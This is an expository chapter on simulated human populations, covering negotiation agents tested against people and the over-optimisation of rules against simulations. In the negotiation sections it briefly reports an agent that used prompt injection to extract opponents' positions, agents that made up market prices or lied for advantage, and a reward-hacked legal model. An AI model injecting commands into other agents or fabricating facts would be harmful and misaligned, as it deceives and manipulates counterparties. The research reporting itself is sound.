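Companies already sell simulated populations. Huxiu's *AI开始预测人类* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, describes two of the best-funded. Simile, founded by researchers behind the interview-based agents, is valued at $2 billion. It built 400,000 digital twins for the American pharmacy chain CVS, to help patients take their medicine as prescribed. Aaru, valued at nearly $1 billion, builds populations quickly from public and licensed data. It closely reproduced a complex survey by the consultancy EY in a day, but its forecast of the 2024 election was wrong.

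None of this is strong evidence for or against forecasts of how people respond to a rule. A match with an existing survey shows that the agents can give typical answers, which earlier tests had already found. One wrong call in a close election is weak evidence, because good forecasters often get such races wrong too. A long public record of forecasts made before the results were known would be much more informative. For Simile, the most relevant published test is the interview study, in which the agents predicted survey answers well but predicted choices about real money no better than simpler methods did. Taking medicine is a behaviour, so the relevant test for CVS is whether patients who receive the recommended reminders take more of their pills than those who don't.

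Some validation figures measure only how consistently agents follow their assigned traits. MatrAIx, a project led by researchers at Harvard and MIT, has 8.3 billion artificial personas, and Huxiu reports that its agents followed their traits in 91.5% of controlled tests. An agent told to be thrifty may act thriftily every time and still behave differently from thrifty people. The polling company YouGov (2026) takes a more useful approach, advertising a product in which AI twins answer a question at once and members of its panel check the answer within 30 minutes. This can catch a wrong answer to a question about a proposed rule, but not a wrong prediction of how people would behave after living under the rule.

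Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, interviewed Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, whose team wrote guidelines for political parties that want to use simulated focus groups. Novelli advises against using them to learn how voters understand politics, because they miss the silences, embarrassment and body language of a real group. He says a party may use them to test a message if the decision is minor and the simulated voters are realistic enough, but not to decide whether to join an alliance. These rules resemble the distinction between rehearsal and forecasting, but they also depend on how serious a mistake would be. Novelli sees many problems with personas that a chatbot simply invents. One is that language models imitate average people well and outliers badly, and outliers often influence other people's opinions. His team ranks digital twins of particular people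 among the most accurate simulated voters, although the weak correlations in Peng's study suggest that the extra detail may help less than one would expect.

Jennifer Stromer-Galley, a professor at Syracuse University who studies political campaigns, raised a different problem with Karpas. Politicians who consult simulated voters may repeat the simulated opinions in public, and their speeches help shape what real voters think. Later polls could then match the simulation partly because campaigns had acted on it, making it look more accurate than it was when they first used it.

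## Do negotiation tactics learned against artificial opponents work on people?

Simulations can help players as well as the people who set the rules. A player can practise against artificial opponents, find the tactic that earns the most, and then use it on people. A tactic is easier to test than a tax or a moderation rule because the test needs only two people, one to try it and one to respond.

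### An offer of one coin

In the ultimatum game described earlier, a proposer offers to split 10 coins with a responder, and both get nothing if the responder rejects the offer. A proposer trained against a responder that only maximises its own coins learns to offer 1 coin and keep 9.

Suppose, for illustration, that people accept an offer of 1 coin 30% of the time and an offer of 4 coins 95% of the time. Offering 1 coin earns an average of 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 coins, and offering 4 earns 0.95 × 6 = 5.7. Offering 1 coin, the best tactic against the artificial responder, therefore earns less than half as much as offering 4 when the responders are people. It would earn more only if people accepted it more than about 63% of the time.

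A 2004 meta-analysis by Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen combined 37 papers on the ultimatum game. Proposers offered 40% of the money on average, and responders rejected 16% of offers. Colin Camerer's 2003 survey found that people rejected about half of offers below a fifth of the money. With 10 coins to split, offering 1 would then earn the proposer 4.5 on average, while offering 4 would earn about 5 even if people rejected it 16% of the time. The gap is much smaller than in the illustration, but offering 4 still earns more. The meta-analysis also found fewer rejections when more money was at stake, so a low offer may do better in a large business deal than in a laboratory.

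### When practice against copies is enough

In some games, a player doesn't need to know anything about people. Someone who picks rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent. This is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every such game has an equilibrium strategy with a guaranteed average result, whatever the opponent does. Self-play can come close to this strategy, because an agent that trains against copies of itself loses whenever it leaves a weakness open. Programs trained this way, without any human games, have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go. But the guarantee covers only the worst case, and the random player still only breaks even against someone who always plays rock.

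The guarantee no longer holds when players can gain by working together. Suppose two allies, A and B, each earn 1 point if one attacks and the other supports the attack, and nothing otherwise. "A attacks" and "B attacks" are both equilibria. If agents that trained together settled on A attacking, but people are used to B attacking, an agent playing A will attack while its human ally also attacks, and it will earn nothing every time. Tossing a coin would have earned it half a point on average. More practice against copies of itself doesn't help, because attacking as A always works with them.

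Bargaining has the same problem, since both sides gain from a deal but compete over its terms. The best offer is 4 coins if responders refuse anything lower, but 1 coin if they accept anything. Training can therefore settle on terms that people would refuse.

### Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy is the clearest test, because researchers have tried self-play on versions with and without cooperation. Seven players fight over a map of Europe, write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. Units can support other players' attacks, so players need allies, although only one player can win outright. In the no-press version, players cannot talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

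In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without using human games. They first used a two-player version in which France fights Austria, with no possible allies. Over 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it beforehand, DORA scored 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck. A program trained specifically to exploit DORA scored about 90% against it, but the human experts did not find its weaknesses.

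The researchers then trained a DORA for the seven-player game, in which seven equally good players would each score 14.3% on average. A lone DORA among six copies of SearchBot, a program built from human games, scored 11.0%. A lone SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%. Both did poorly when playing alone among copies of the other, which would not have happened if DORA had simply been the weaker player. Two DORAs that differed only in the random numbers used in training also did badly with each other, scoring 7.5% and 3.2% when one played alone among six copies of the other. The most likely explanation is that each training run settled on its own conventions.

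In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the researchers kept self-play but penalised the agent for departing from human play. They first trained a behavioural clone on human games, then had each player maximise

$$u_i(\pi) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is the player's expected score, $\pi_i$ is the probability it gives to each move, and $\tau_i$ is the probability the clone gives. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. For a single decision in which move $a$ has an expected score of $Q(a)$, the best compromise is

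$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, although B has the higher expected score (0.25 against 0.20). With $\lambda = 0.1$, the player chooses B about 15% of the time, close to the human rate. With $\lambda = 0.01$, it chooses B about 94% of the time. The agent, called Diplodocus, assumes that the other players' values of $\lambda$ range up to 0.1 but uses a very small one itself, so it expects roughly human behaviour from the others and looks for the strongest reply.

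The researchers tested two versions of Diplodocus, along with DORA and an agent trained to play the best reply to clones, in 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that one player was a program but not which one.

| Agent | Training | Average score (standard error) | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a penalty, closer to human play | 27% (4) | 1 |
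| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a penalty, further from human play | 26% (4) | 3 |
| BRBot | Best reply to clones | 23% (4) | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% (3) | 32 |

Self-play had beaten top players at the two-player game, but here it did about as well as an average participant in a group that included beginners. Diplodocus was clearly ahead of DORA, but its lead over BRBot could be chance. Starting self-play from human games was not enough by itself. An agent trained this way without a penalty for departing from human play drifted away from it, and scored 15% in a separate contest among programs, compared with 28% and 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus.

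These agents could not negotiate in words. Later in 2022, Meta presented Cicero, which wrote messages to the other players and used a model of human play to plan its moves. Across 40 online games, it scored more than twice the human average.

### Cooking together

Diplomacy mixes cooperation with rivalry, but agents can fail with people even when everyone has the same goal. Carroll, Shah, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, used a game based on Overcooked, in which two players share a kitchen and score points by cooking and serving soup. Agents trained with copies of themselves did very well with those copies. When paired with a model of a human player, they did much worse than agents trained with that model. The same pattern appeared less strongly with real people, which is a reason not to rely on simulated people to estimate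 the size of an effect. The agents trained with the human model did better mainly because they adapted to what their partner was doing.

Later researchers tried training agents with many different partners instead of on human data. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes one such agent whose human partner wanted to make tomato soup. The agent kept adding onions, and the mixed soups were worthless. Its training partners had cooked in many styles, but all had aimed for the highest score, and none had preferred tomatoes. An agent in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), trained to handle a variety of conventions, did better. In one kitchen layout, it scored higher with 25 ordinary users than an expert human partner did, though the difference was barely statistically significant.

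### Learning to haggle

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) describes some of the earliest agents to learn bargaining in words, developed at Facebook. The agents learned from recorded conversations in which two people divided a set of objects that each valued differently. Some agents only imitated the people. Others also learned to maximise their points by negotiating with a simulated partner, and these bargained better. They learned to pretend to want an object that was worth nothing to them so they could concede it later.

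The gains were larger with the simulated partner than with people. Many people chose to leave with nothing rather than give in to an opponent that would not compromise, so the agents that bargained harder reached fewer deals. Training with the simulated partner had not prepared the agents for this, just as training with the responder that accepts 1 coin doesn't prepare a proposer for people.

Newer agents learn different bad habits. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained small language models by reinforcement in simulated negotiations. The models became more selective about what they conceded, which is sensible for anyone. But some learned to make up market prices to support their demands. The simulation contained no information about comparable prices, but a person buying a used car can look them up. The paper treats the bluffing as a limitation.

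A tactic can also fail because the setting changes. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) measures how much worse a negotiator does when it has learned by reinforcement to close deals in isolation and then faces rival agents and scarcity. All the players were programs, so human psychology did not cause the drop.

### Warmth, anchors and anger

According to MIT Sloan (2026), Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers. The largest source of advice on which tactics work is a competition among language models. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) invited 278 people from more than 40 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents, then ran 180,098 negotiations among the agents over a chair, a flat and a job. A language model rated each set of instructions for warmth and dominance.

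Warm agents earned more overall because they reached more deals, but they earned less per deal than cold agents. Dominant agents earned more per deal. The value of warmth therefore depends on how easily the other side walks away. Suppose a warm agent reaches a deal in 90% of its negotiations and earns 5 points per deal, while a tough agent reaches one in 70% and earns 6. The warm agent averages 4.5 points per negotiation and the tough one 4.2. If the tough agent reached a deal in 80% of its negotiations, it would average 4.8, more than the warm one.

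Models and people may well differ in how often they walk away from a negotiation. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) describes experiments by Kirshner and colleagues in which language-model agents negotiated much as people do but were more likely to reach a deal. The earlier paper includes one check against people, in which human and model ratings of how satisfied a counterpart would feel correlated at 0.576. Vaccaro and colleagues take this as a sign that their findings extend to people, but the correlation is moderate and concerns satisfaction, not whether someone would walk away. The instructions also differed in many ways besides warmth, so people who wrote warm instructions may have written better ones overall.

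Experiments with people have found mixed effects of warmth, according to Vaccaro and Curhan's summary. In one study, a warm style hurt negotiators' results when they haggled over a fixed amount of money. In another, deliberate displays of positive emotion helped negotiators close deals and gain concessions. The models' pattern of more deals on worse terms is compatible with both findings. Warmth may therefore work in a broadly similar way on people and models, but the competition can't show how much of it a human negotiator should use.

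The evidence on anchoring, the pull of the first number on the final price, is less encouraging. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), people opened at about $230,000, near the middle of the range both sides could accept. Language-model buyers all opened at $225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept. Several model sellers revealed their lowest acceptable price early, against their instructions. A buyer who practised on them might learn to wait for the seller to reveal this price, which few human sellers would do. The models also stuck to fixed points regardless of their bargaining power. The paper's conclusion that better models do not negotiate better is out of date, since it rests on small models from 2024 and 2025 and later ones have done much better.

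How people respond to anger, the closest these studies come to threats, depends a lot on their bargaining power. Vaccaro and Curhan cite an experiment in which angry negotiators won concessions only from people with poor alternatives to a deal. If models respond to pressure the same way whatever their alternatives, a person who practised on them would not learn when to use pressure.

Other tactics rely on weaknesses that only models have. One of the agents that claimed the most value in the competition used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages to make its opponents reveal their positions. Walsh notes in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that people would probably recognise such a request as inappropriate.

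How people respond also depends on whether they think they are facing a human or an AI. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), people's opening offers averaged 3.33 points to opponents labelled human and 2.39 to opponents labelled AI. A company can't assume that people will treat its AI negotiator as they would a salesperson.

### When people get the advice

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 216 people with language models in a game where three players trade coloured chips that each values differently. The two groups earned similar totals, but the models made cautious offers and accepted most of those they received, while people rejected more. Similar totals can therefore hide differences in behaviour that matter when choosing a tactic.

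In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) then tested whether an agent that did well in simulation could help people play this game. Groups of copies of the agent achieved 59.5% of the largest possible gain, compared with 53.7% for groups of people. The researchers gave 243 people access to the agent in three forms: an adviser that suggested moves, a coach that commented on the player's own plans, and a delegate that played for them.

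| Form of help | Change in the group's share of the possible gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Adviser | +0.6 |
| Coach | +2.6 |
| Delegate | +8.4 |

Only the delegate's effect was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. It was also larger than the copies' 5.8-point advantage in simulation, which suggests that luck inflated it. The comparison groups came from the earlier study, so the researchers did not randomly assign who got help.

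With the adviser, accepted offers that used the agent's help created 20% more value than those players made alone. But players often changed or ignored the agent's suggestions. They had 60 seconds a turn, of which the agent used about 10, so more time might have helped. Players still preferred the adviser to the delegate, by 44% to 19%. Advice that works when an agent follows it exactly may achieve little when people can change or ignore it.

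AI coaching before a negotiation has not shown an obvious advantage either. *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (Duddu, Min and colleagues, 2025) compared 267 people who prepared with a purpose-built AI coach, ChatGPT or a traditional handbook. People valued the chance to rehearse but often found the AI's guidance wordy and fragmented. The study did not test tactics discovered in simulation, because the coach used an established theory of human negotiation and the study concerned how prepared people were.

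Language models can bargain well against people. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) paired GPT-5 with business students at the end of a negotiation course. GPT-5 took 60.3% of the available gain when haggling over the price of a property. In a hiring negotiation with several issues, it took 46.2%, which was not significantly different from the students' share. The students always sold the property and GPT-5 always bought it, so part of its advantage there may come from the role. In a separate contest between models, those that lied more than their opponents took a slightly larger share. But each of those negotiations was a single encounter, whereas a supplier who discovers a lie can refuse the next contract.

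The evidence for each kind of advice is uneven.

| Advice | Result against artificial opponents | Result against people |
|---|---|---|
| Make a very low offer | Best against a responder that only wants coins | Often rejected |
| Bargain harder, as learned from reward | Large gains | Smaller gains, fewer deals |
| Be warm | More deals on worse terms | Mixed |
| Be dominant or angry | Better terms when there is a deal | Anger worked on people with poor alternatives |
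| Lie about facts | Slightly larger share | No test in these studies |
| Use prompt injection | Among the best at claiming value | No test in these studies |
| Follow an agent's suggested trades | Higher total than human groups | No clear gain |

None of these experiments taught people a tactic discovered in simulation and then had them use it unaided against other people. Such a test would be fairly cheap. If a negotiator's share of the gain typically varies by 20 percentage points around its average, and a tactic raises it by 5 points, about 250 negotiations with the tactic and 250 without it would detect the effect 80% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues ran about 180,000 negotiations between models.

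## What goes wrong when an institution is optimised against a simulated population?

Real people may respond to a rule differently from simulated people. Testing thousands of rules in simulation and keeping the best adds a second source of error, because the winner is likely to be a rule that the simulation overrates, even if the simulation is not biased for or against any rule.

### The optimiser's curse

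Suppose a planner compares 100 sharing rules. Their true values to people vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the simulation adds a random error to each, also with a standard deviation of 1. The simulated scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve lies 2.51 standard deviations above the average, so the winner typically scores about 3.5. A rule with a simulated score of $s$ has an expected true value of

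$$E[v \mid s] = s\,\frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

where $\sigma_v$ is the standard deviation of the true values and $\sigma_e$ that of the errors. Here the fraction is one half, so the winner delivers about 1.8.

| Standard deviation of the errors | Winner's score in simulation | What it delivers on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 1.1 |

When a simulation is less accurate, the rule that scores best in it has a higher predicted value but a lower real one. If the rule already in force is known to be worth 1.5, a planner whose errors have a standard deviation of 2 will replace it, expecting to gain about 4.1 but actually losing 0.4.

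*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this problem its name. In one example, three options are all worth zero, yet the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. This overestimate shrinks when the true values lie further apart, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in a correction to their figures. A rule that is far better than its rivals is therefore a safer choice than one that wins narrowly.

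The remedy is to shrink every score towards the average, using the formula above, before comparing them. Andrew Gelman says in *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) that he and a colleague reached a similar Bayesian solution at about the same time as Smith and Winkler. Shrinking can change which rule scores highest if some scores are noisier than others. For example, an unfamiliar rule that scores 3 with an error of 2 shrinks to 0.6, while a familiar one that scores 2 with an error of 0.5 shrinks to 1.6.

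To shrink the scores correctly, a planner has to know how large the errors are, which only tests on people can show. With language-model participants, the errors may be large. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite effect where the human study had found one. Excluding human effects close to zero, 54% of the simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the published size.

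If the simulation's errors are purely random, searching more rules still finds a better one on average, although the simulation overestimates its performance by more. When the rules' true values and the errors are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring of 10,000 rules scores about 5.4 in simulation and delivers about 2.7 in practice, while the top-scoring of 100 delivers about 1.8. If the errors are not random, searching more rules can also lead to a worse rule.

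### When the search finds a flaw

Some systematic errors are harmless, such as that of the agents who always gave three coins too few. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that whether an error does harm depends on how it relates to the options the search favours.

In another version of the flat tax example, the agents have the same elasticity as people, 0.2, and the only difference is that people can hide income. People hide none at rates up to 50%, then an extra 2% of their income for every percentage point above that.

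| Tax rate | Simulated revenue | Income that people hide | Actual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.435 | 0% | 0.435 |
| 60% | 0.500 | 20% | 0.400 |
| 70% | 0.550 | 40% | 0.330 |
| 83% | 0.582 | 66% | 0.198 |

Above a tax rate of 50%, simulated revenue keeps rising while actual revenue falls. The search ends at 83%, where the government collects less than half of what it would have collected at 50%. If nobody had ever lived under a rate above 50%, the simulation would have matched all past data perfectly.

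This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The rule that DeepMind's researchers trained on selfish players failed similarly when rich people stopped giving.

A simulation can predict well on average and still mislead a search. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a generator with three possible outputs. Two are common, with true values of 0.9 and 0.6, and one is rare, with a true value of 0.4. The learned score ranks the common outputs correctly, at 0.62 and 0.48, but is highest for the rare one, at 0.64. Without optimisation, the average true value is 0.74. A search that maximises the score always produces the rare output, which lowers the true value to 0.4.

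### How fast over-optimisation sets in

The closest measurements come from chatbot training. Companies train a reward model, a neural network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and then optimise the chatbot's answers against it. Like a behavioural clone, a reward model learns human choices from limited records, and optimisation then exploits its errors.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, wanted to follow the true score throughout the search, which would have taken too many human judgements. They therefore used a large reward model in place of people. It judged 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these judgements. Then they searched for answers that the smaller models rated highly. When the search generated many answers and kept the best-rated one, the true score followed

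$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$d$ measures how far the chosen answers are from those the chatbot gave before the search, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, falls to zero at twice that distance, and is negative beyond that. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results of searches of up to 60,000.

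Purely random errors like those in the optimiser's curse cannot cause such a decline, because with errors of that kind the expected true value always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the search leaving the range of answers the reward model was trained on. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better, which stops being true beyond some length.

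More human data pushes the peak further out, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They proved that the gain cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ is the distance that the search may travel (roughly $d^2$), $\sigma$ is the spread of true values, and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. If the gain grows with the square root of $\log M$, as it roughly did in their experiments, 500 times as much data buys only about 40% more. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the search distance $K$ grow in line with $\log M$. A shorter search misses improvements, and a longer one risks over-optimisation.

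Both experiments used a model in place of people, and Aouad and colleagues leave a test with human preferences to future work. An institution may also have fewer possible designs to search than a text does. A sharing rule with one adjustable number has few settings in which a flaw could go unnoticed. But the tax planner in the AI Economist chose one of 21 rates for each of seven brackets, so it had 1.8 billion possible schedules in each tax period.

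In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions earned higher and higher rewards while its accuracy on 320 new questions fell by 43 percentage points. Its answers became longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

Better predictions do not necessarily prevent such failures. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined a simulator used to teach a four-legged robot to walk. Further training made every copy of the simulator better at predicting the robot's movements, but most copies then produced worse walking. The researchers do not know exactly why. The failed gaits strayed 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than the original gait. This evidence comes from a robot rather than a simulated population, but the tax-cut forecasts in the S2-MAS study went wrong in a similar way, since the model that best predicted household spending gave an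 implausible effect for the policy.

A simulation of people doesn't always become inaccurate when it is used for optimisation. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people judged whether something was the work of a human or an AI. The researchers trained a simulator on such judgements, used it to optimise the explanations that people saw, and then showed the optimised explanations to new human participants. Over 11,774 trials, the simulator's predictions of how often people would answer "human" were off by an average of 4.5 percentage points. But each participant decided alone, so the study shows less about rules that work through how people react to one another.

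### Who bears the errors

Searching also spreads the errors unevenly. Suppose the simulation reproduces one group, 90% of the population, well, with errors of 0.5, and reproduces the other 10% badly, with errors of 3. The true effects of the 100 candidate rules have a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and a rule's effect on one group is unrelated to its effect on the other. The planner picks the rule with the highest average score per person.

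| Group | Gain in simulation | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated well (90%) | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Simulated badly (10%) | 2.4 | 0.2 |

A planner who checks the simulated results for fairness will find that both groups gain about equally. In practice, the majority gets 80% of its simulated gain and the minority gets 10%. Comparing the simulation with population totals would hardly reveal this, because an error of 3 for a tenth of the population changes the total by only 0.3.

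Language-model agents are prone to such errors because their personas can turn into stereotypes. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* adds that a rare subgroup can set off a cascade that changes the outcome for everyone, so errors about small groups may lead to large errors in the overall result.

People may also respond in ways that the simulation leaves out, as the taxpayers who hid their income did. Designers can add the responses they know about. The simulated workers in the AI Economist could shift income between years, and they did. *TaxAI* (2023), a later simulator with up to 10,000 agents, includes tax evasion and calibrates its economy with real data. But this only protects against loopholes someone has thought of. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), which applies the AI Economist's method to pandemic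 policy, acknowledges how much its simulation leaves out and does not endorse the simulation's policies for real use.

### Rules that change the behaviour they were fitted to

A rule that works at first may stop working because people adapt to it. Computer scientists study this as performative prediction, in which acting on a prediction changes the outcome it predicted. The founding paper, *Performative Prediction* (2020), gives the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate to a customer it expects to default. The higher payments then make default more likely. As in the Lucas critique, people's behaviour changes in response to the rule, but here the new behaviour also becomes the data for the next prediction.

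Refitting the model every year does not always solve the problem. Suppose that 60% of traders under-report their income when there are no inspections, and that each year the tax office inspects the same percentage of traders as cheated the year before. If every 10-point increase in inspections cuts cheating by 5 points, cheating goes from 60% to 30%, 45% and 37.5%, and eventually settles at 40%. If every 10-point increase cuts cheating by 15 points, inspecting 60% of traders stops all cheating. The next year the office inspects nobody, 60% cheat again, and the cycle repeats.

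*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that a planner who keeps retraining a model is always using one that is out of date. *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) explains that even when retraining settles on a rule, that rule need not be the best one. At a 40% inspection rate, the tax office's forecast is right every year, but inspecting more traders might still cost less than the extra tax it would recover.

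This can also make a pilot misleading. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study predictions that influence both the people in a sample and the wider population. In the worst case, the sample behaves as predicted while the population does the opposite. For example, volunteers in a trial of a new sharing rule might cooperate because they want it to succeed, while the public looks for ways around it.

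### Goals and acceptance

An optimised rule can look like a technical finding when much of it follows from the goal the designer chose. Suppose one tax leaves four people with 60, 80, 100 and 260 coins, and another leaves them with 90, 95, 100 and 115. A planner who maximises total wealth picks the first tax, by 500 coins to 400. A planner who maximises equality times productivity picks the second, by 373 to 293. They would disagree even if the simulation were perfect, because they differ on how much inequality to accept.

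Letting people vote on the rules does not remove this problem, because three players can outvote the fourth. Balaguer and colleagues list this "dictatorship of the majority" among the limits of their method, along with strategic voting.

Even a rule with a widely shared goal may fail because people don't understand it. A tax credit for repairing houses has no effect on a homeowner who can't tell whether they qualify. People may also object to losing money for reasons that nobody can explain to them. In the common-pool experiment, players rated a simple formula as fairer and easier to understand than the neural network that earned them slightly more. Balaguer and colleagues could describe what their network did because it had no memory of earlier rounds, and they say the analysis would have been impossible otherwise.

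### Testing the winner on other simulated populations

The easiest defence is to score the winning rule again on simulated people that the search did not use. If the new simulation's errors are independent of the old ones, the winner from the opening example will score about 1.8 on average, which matches its real performance, instead of 3.5. But simulations often share flaws. If half of the error variance is common to both, the winner will score about 2.7, so the second test will reveal only about half of the overestimate.

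*EVOL* (2026) applied this test to a system that recommends the order in which students should study topics. The researchers trained four new simulators that predicted students' answers about as well as the original, but their estimates of what each student knew had a rank correlation of only 0.62 with the original's. Every recommendation method scored lower on the new simulators. All the simulators had the same design, so this test could not detect flaws in that design. The comparison also did not test the recommendations on real students.

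Teaching, however, has a long record of tests on people. Since the 1960s, researchers have used models of how students learn to search for the best sequence of lessons or exercises. In more than half of the experiments that compared an optimised sequence with a simpler one, students did significantly better with the optimised sequence. The searches worked best when researchers limited them using psychological theories of learning. Checking a sequence on several models of students has also proved useful.

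### Preparing for the worst case

A planner can also choose the rule whose worst result across several simulations is best. With the flat tax, suppose one simulation has an elasticity of 0.2 and another 0.5. Revenue is lower in the second at any tax rate, so the planner chooses the rate that raises the most revenue there, 67%. Compared with a rate of 83%, this raises 0.047 less revenue if the true elasticity is 0.2 and 0.045 more if it is 0.5. However, an implausible simulation can determine the choice. Adding one with an elasticity of 2 would lower the rate to 33%, which raises only 0.272 if the true elasticity is 0.5, compared with 0.385 at the 67% rate.

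Zhao, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents*, tried this defence in the AI Economist. They trained the simulated workers to lower the planner's score, as long as the workers lost no more than a set amount of their own utility. The planner therefore had to prepare for any behaviour that was nearly as good for the workers as their best option. The researchers then changed the workers' risk aversion, which determines how quickly extra coins lose value to a worker. The table shows the scores for equality times productivity.

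| Workers' risk aversion | No tax | Saez formula | Ordinary planner | Robust planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 527 | 597 | 628 | 646 |
| 0.19 | 427 | 487 | 515 | 514 |
| 0.23 (used in training) | 326 | 381 | 386 | 375 |
| 0.27 | 162 | 189 | 123 | 164 |

When risk aversion rose from 0.23 to 0.27, the ordinary planner did worse than having no tax. The robust planner did better, and it lost little under the original conditions. Zhao and colleagues describe the robust planner as within a standard error of the best result for every type of worker, but at 0.27 it was 25 points behind the Saez formula, with a standard error of about 9. A small change in one setting was enough to reverse the ranking, which shows how fragile an optimised rule can be. Zhao and colleagues tested only simulated workers, so the result does not show that a robust planner does better with people.

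### Staying close to what people have experienced

Another defence is to limit how far a new rule may differ from rules that people have already lived under. In the example with hidden income, a government that limits itself to 10 points above the familiar 50% will set a rate of 60% and collect 0.400. That is less than before, but the government discovers the evasion while losing much less revenue than if it had jumped to 83%. *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (2024) likewise finds that a user simulator is informative about new policies if its training data is varied enough and the policies are not radically different from earlier ones.

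Such a limit can rule out a much better but unfamiliar rule, and it doesn't improve the search itself. When Gao and colleagues penalised distance from the original answers, the penalty stopped the search earlier but did not raise the true score at any given distance. Distance can also be hard to measure for institutions, because a small change in a tax threshold may matter more than a large change in a rate that nobody pays. One alternative is to measure how much several clones disagree about a rule. In the robot experiment, disagreement among the simulator's internal networks was a better predictor of how well the robot would walk than the simulator's prediction errors were.

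A planner can move further from the original human data if it changes the rule in small steps and researchers collect new data after each one. In the seven-cycle experiment on pot-sharing, Balaguer and colleagues limited the planner to 2,000 training updates in each cycle except the last, so that the clones did not have to predict behaviour too far from their recordings. They did not test a planner without the limit, so it is unclear how much the limit contributed to the final rule's success. The study involved 1,656 people and cost about $40,000, even though the game has only four players and takes minutes.

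Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing the same total search into $k$ rounds, with new data for each, adds $\beta d \log k$ to the true score when the search uses reinforcement learning. Going from one round to two therefore adds as much as going from two to four, though the second step needs twice as much new data. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but with diminishing gains. By Gao and colleagues' calculation, extra rounds do not correct for random errors.

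The best evidence from people for staying close to human behaviour comes from the game Diplomacy, where agents penalised for departing from human play scored about twice as much as the agent trained without human data. That experiment tested tactics within the game, not the design of its rules. It also changed the use of human data and the penalty together, so it can't separate their effects.

### Simple rules and guarantees

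Choosing among fewer, simpler rules narrows the gap between the chosen rule's simulated score and what it delivers, but doesn't by itself make the rule better. With 10 candidates and errors of 1, the winner scores about 2.2 and delivers about 1.1, whereas the winner among 100 delivers 1.8. Simpler rules help when complicated ones are more likely to exploit a flaw in the simulation, or when people have to understand a rule for it to work.

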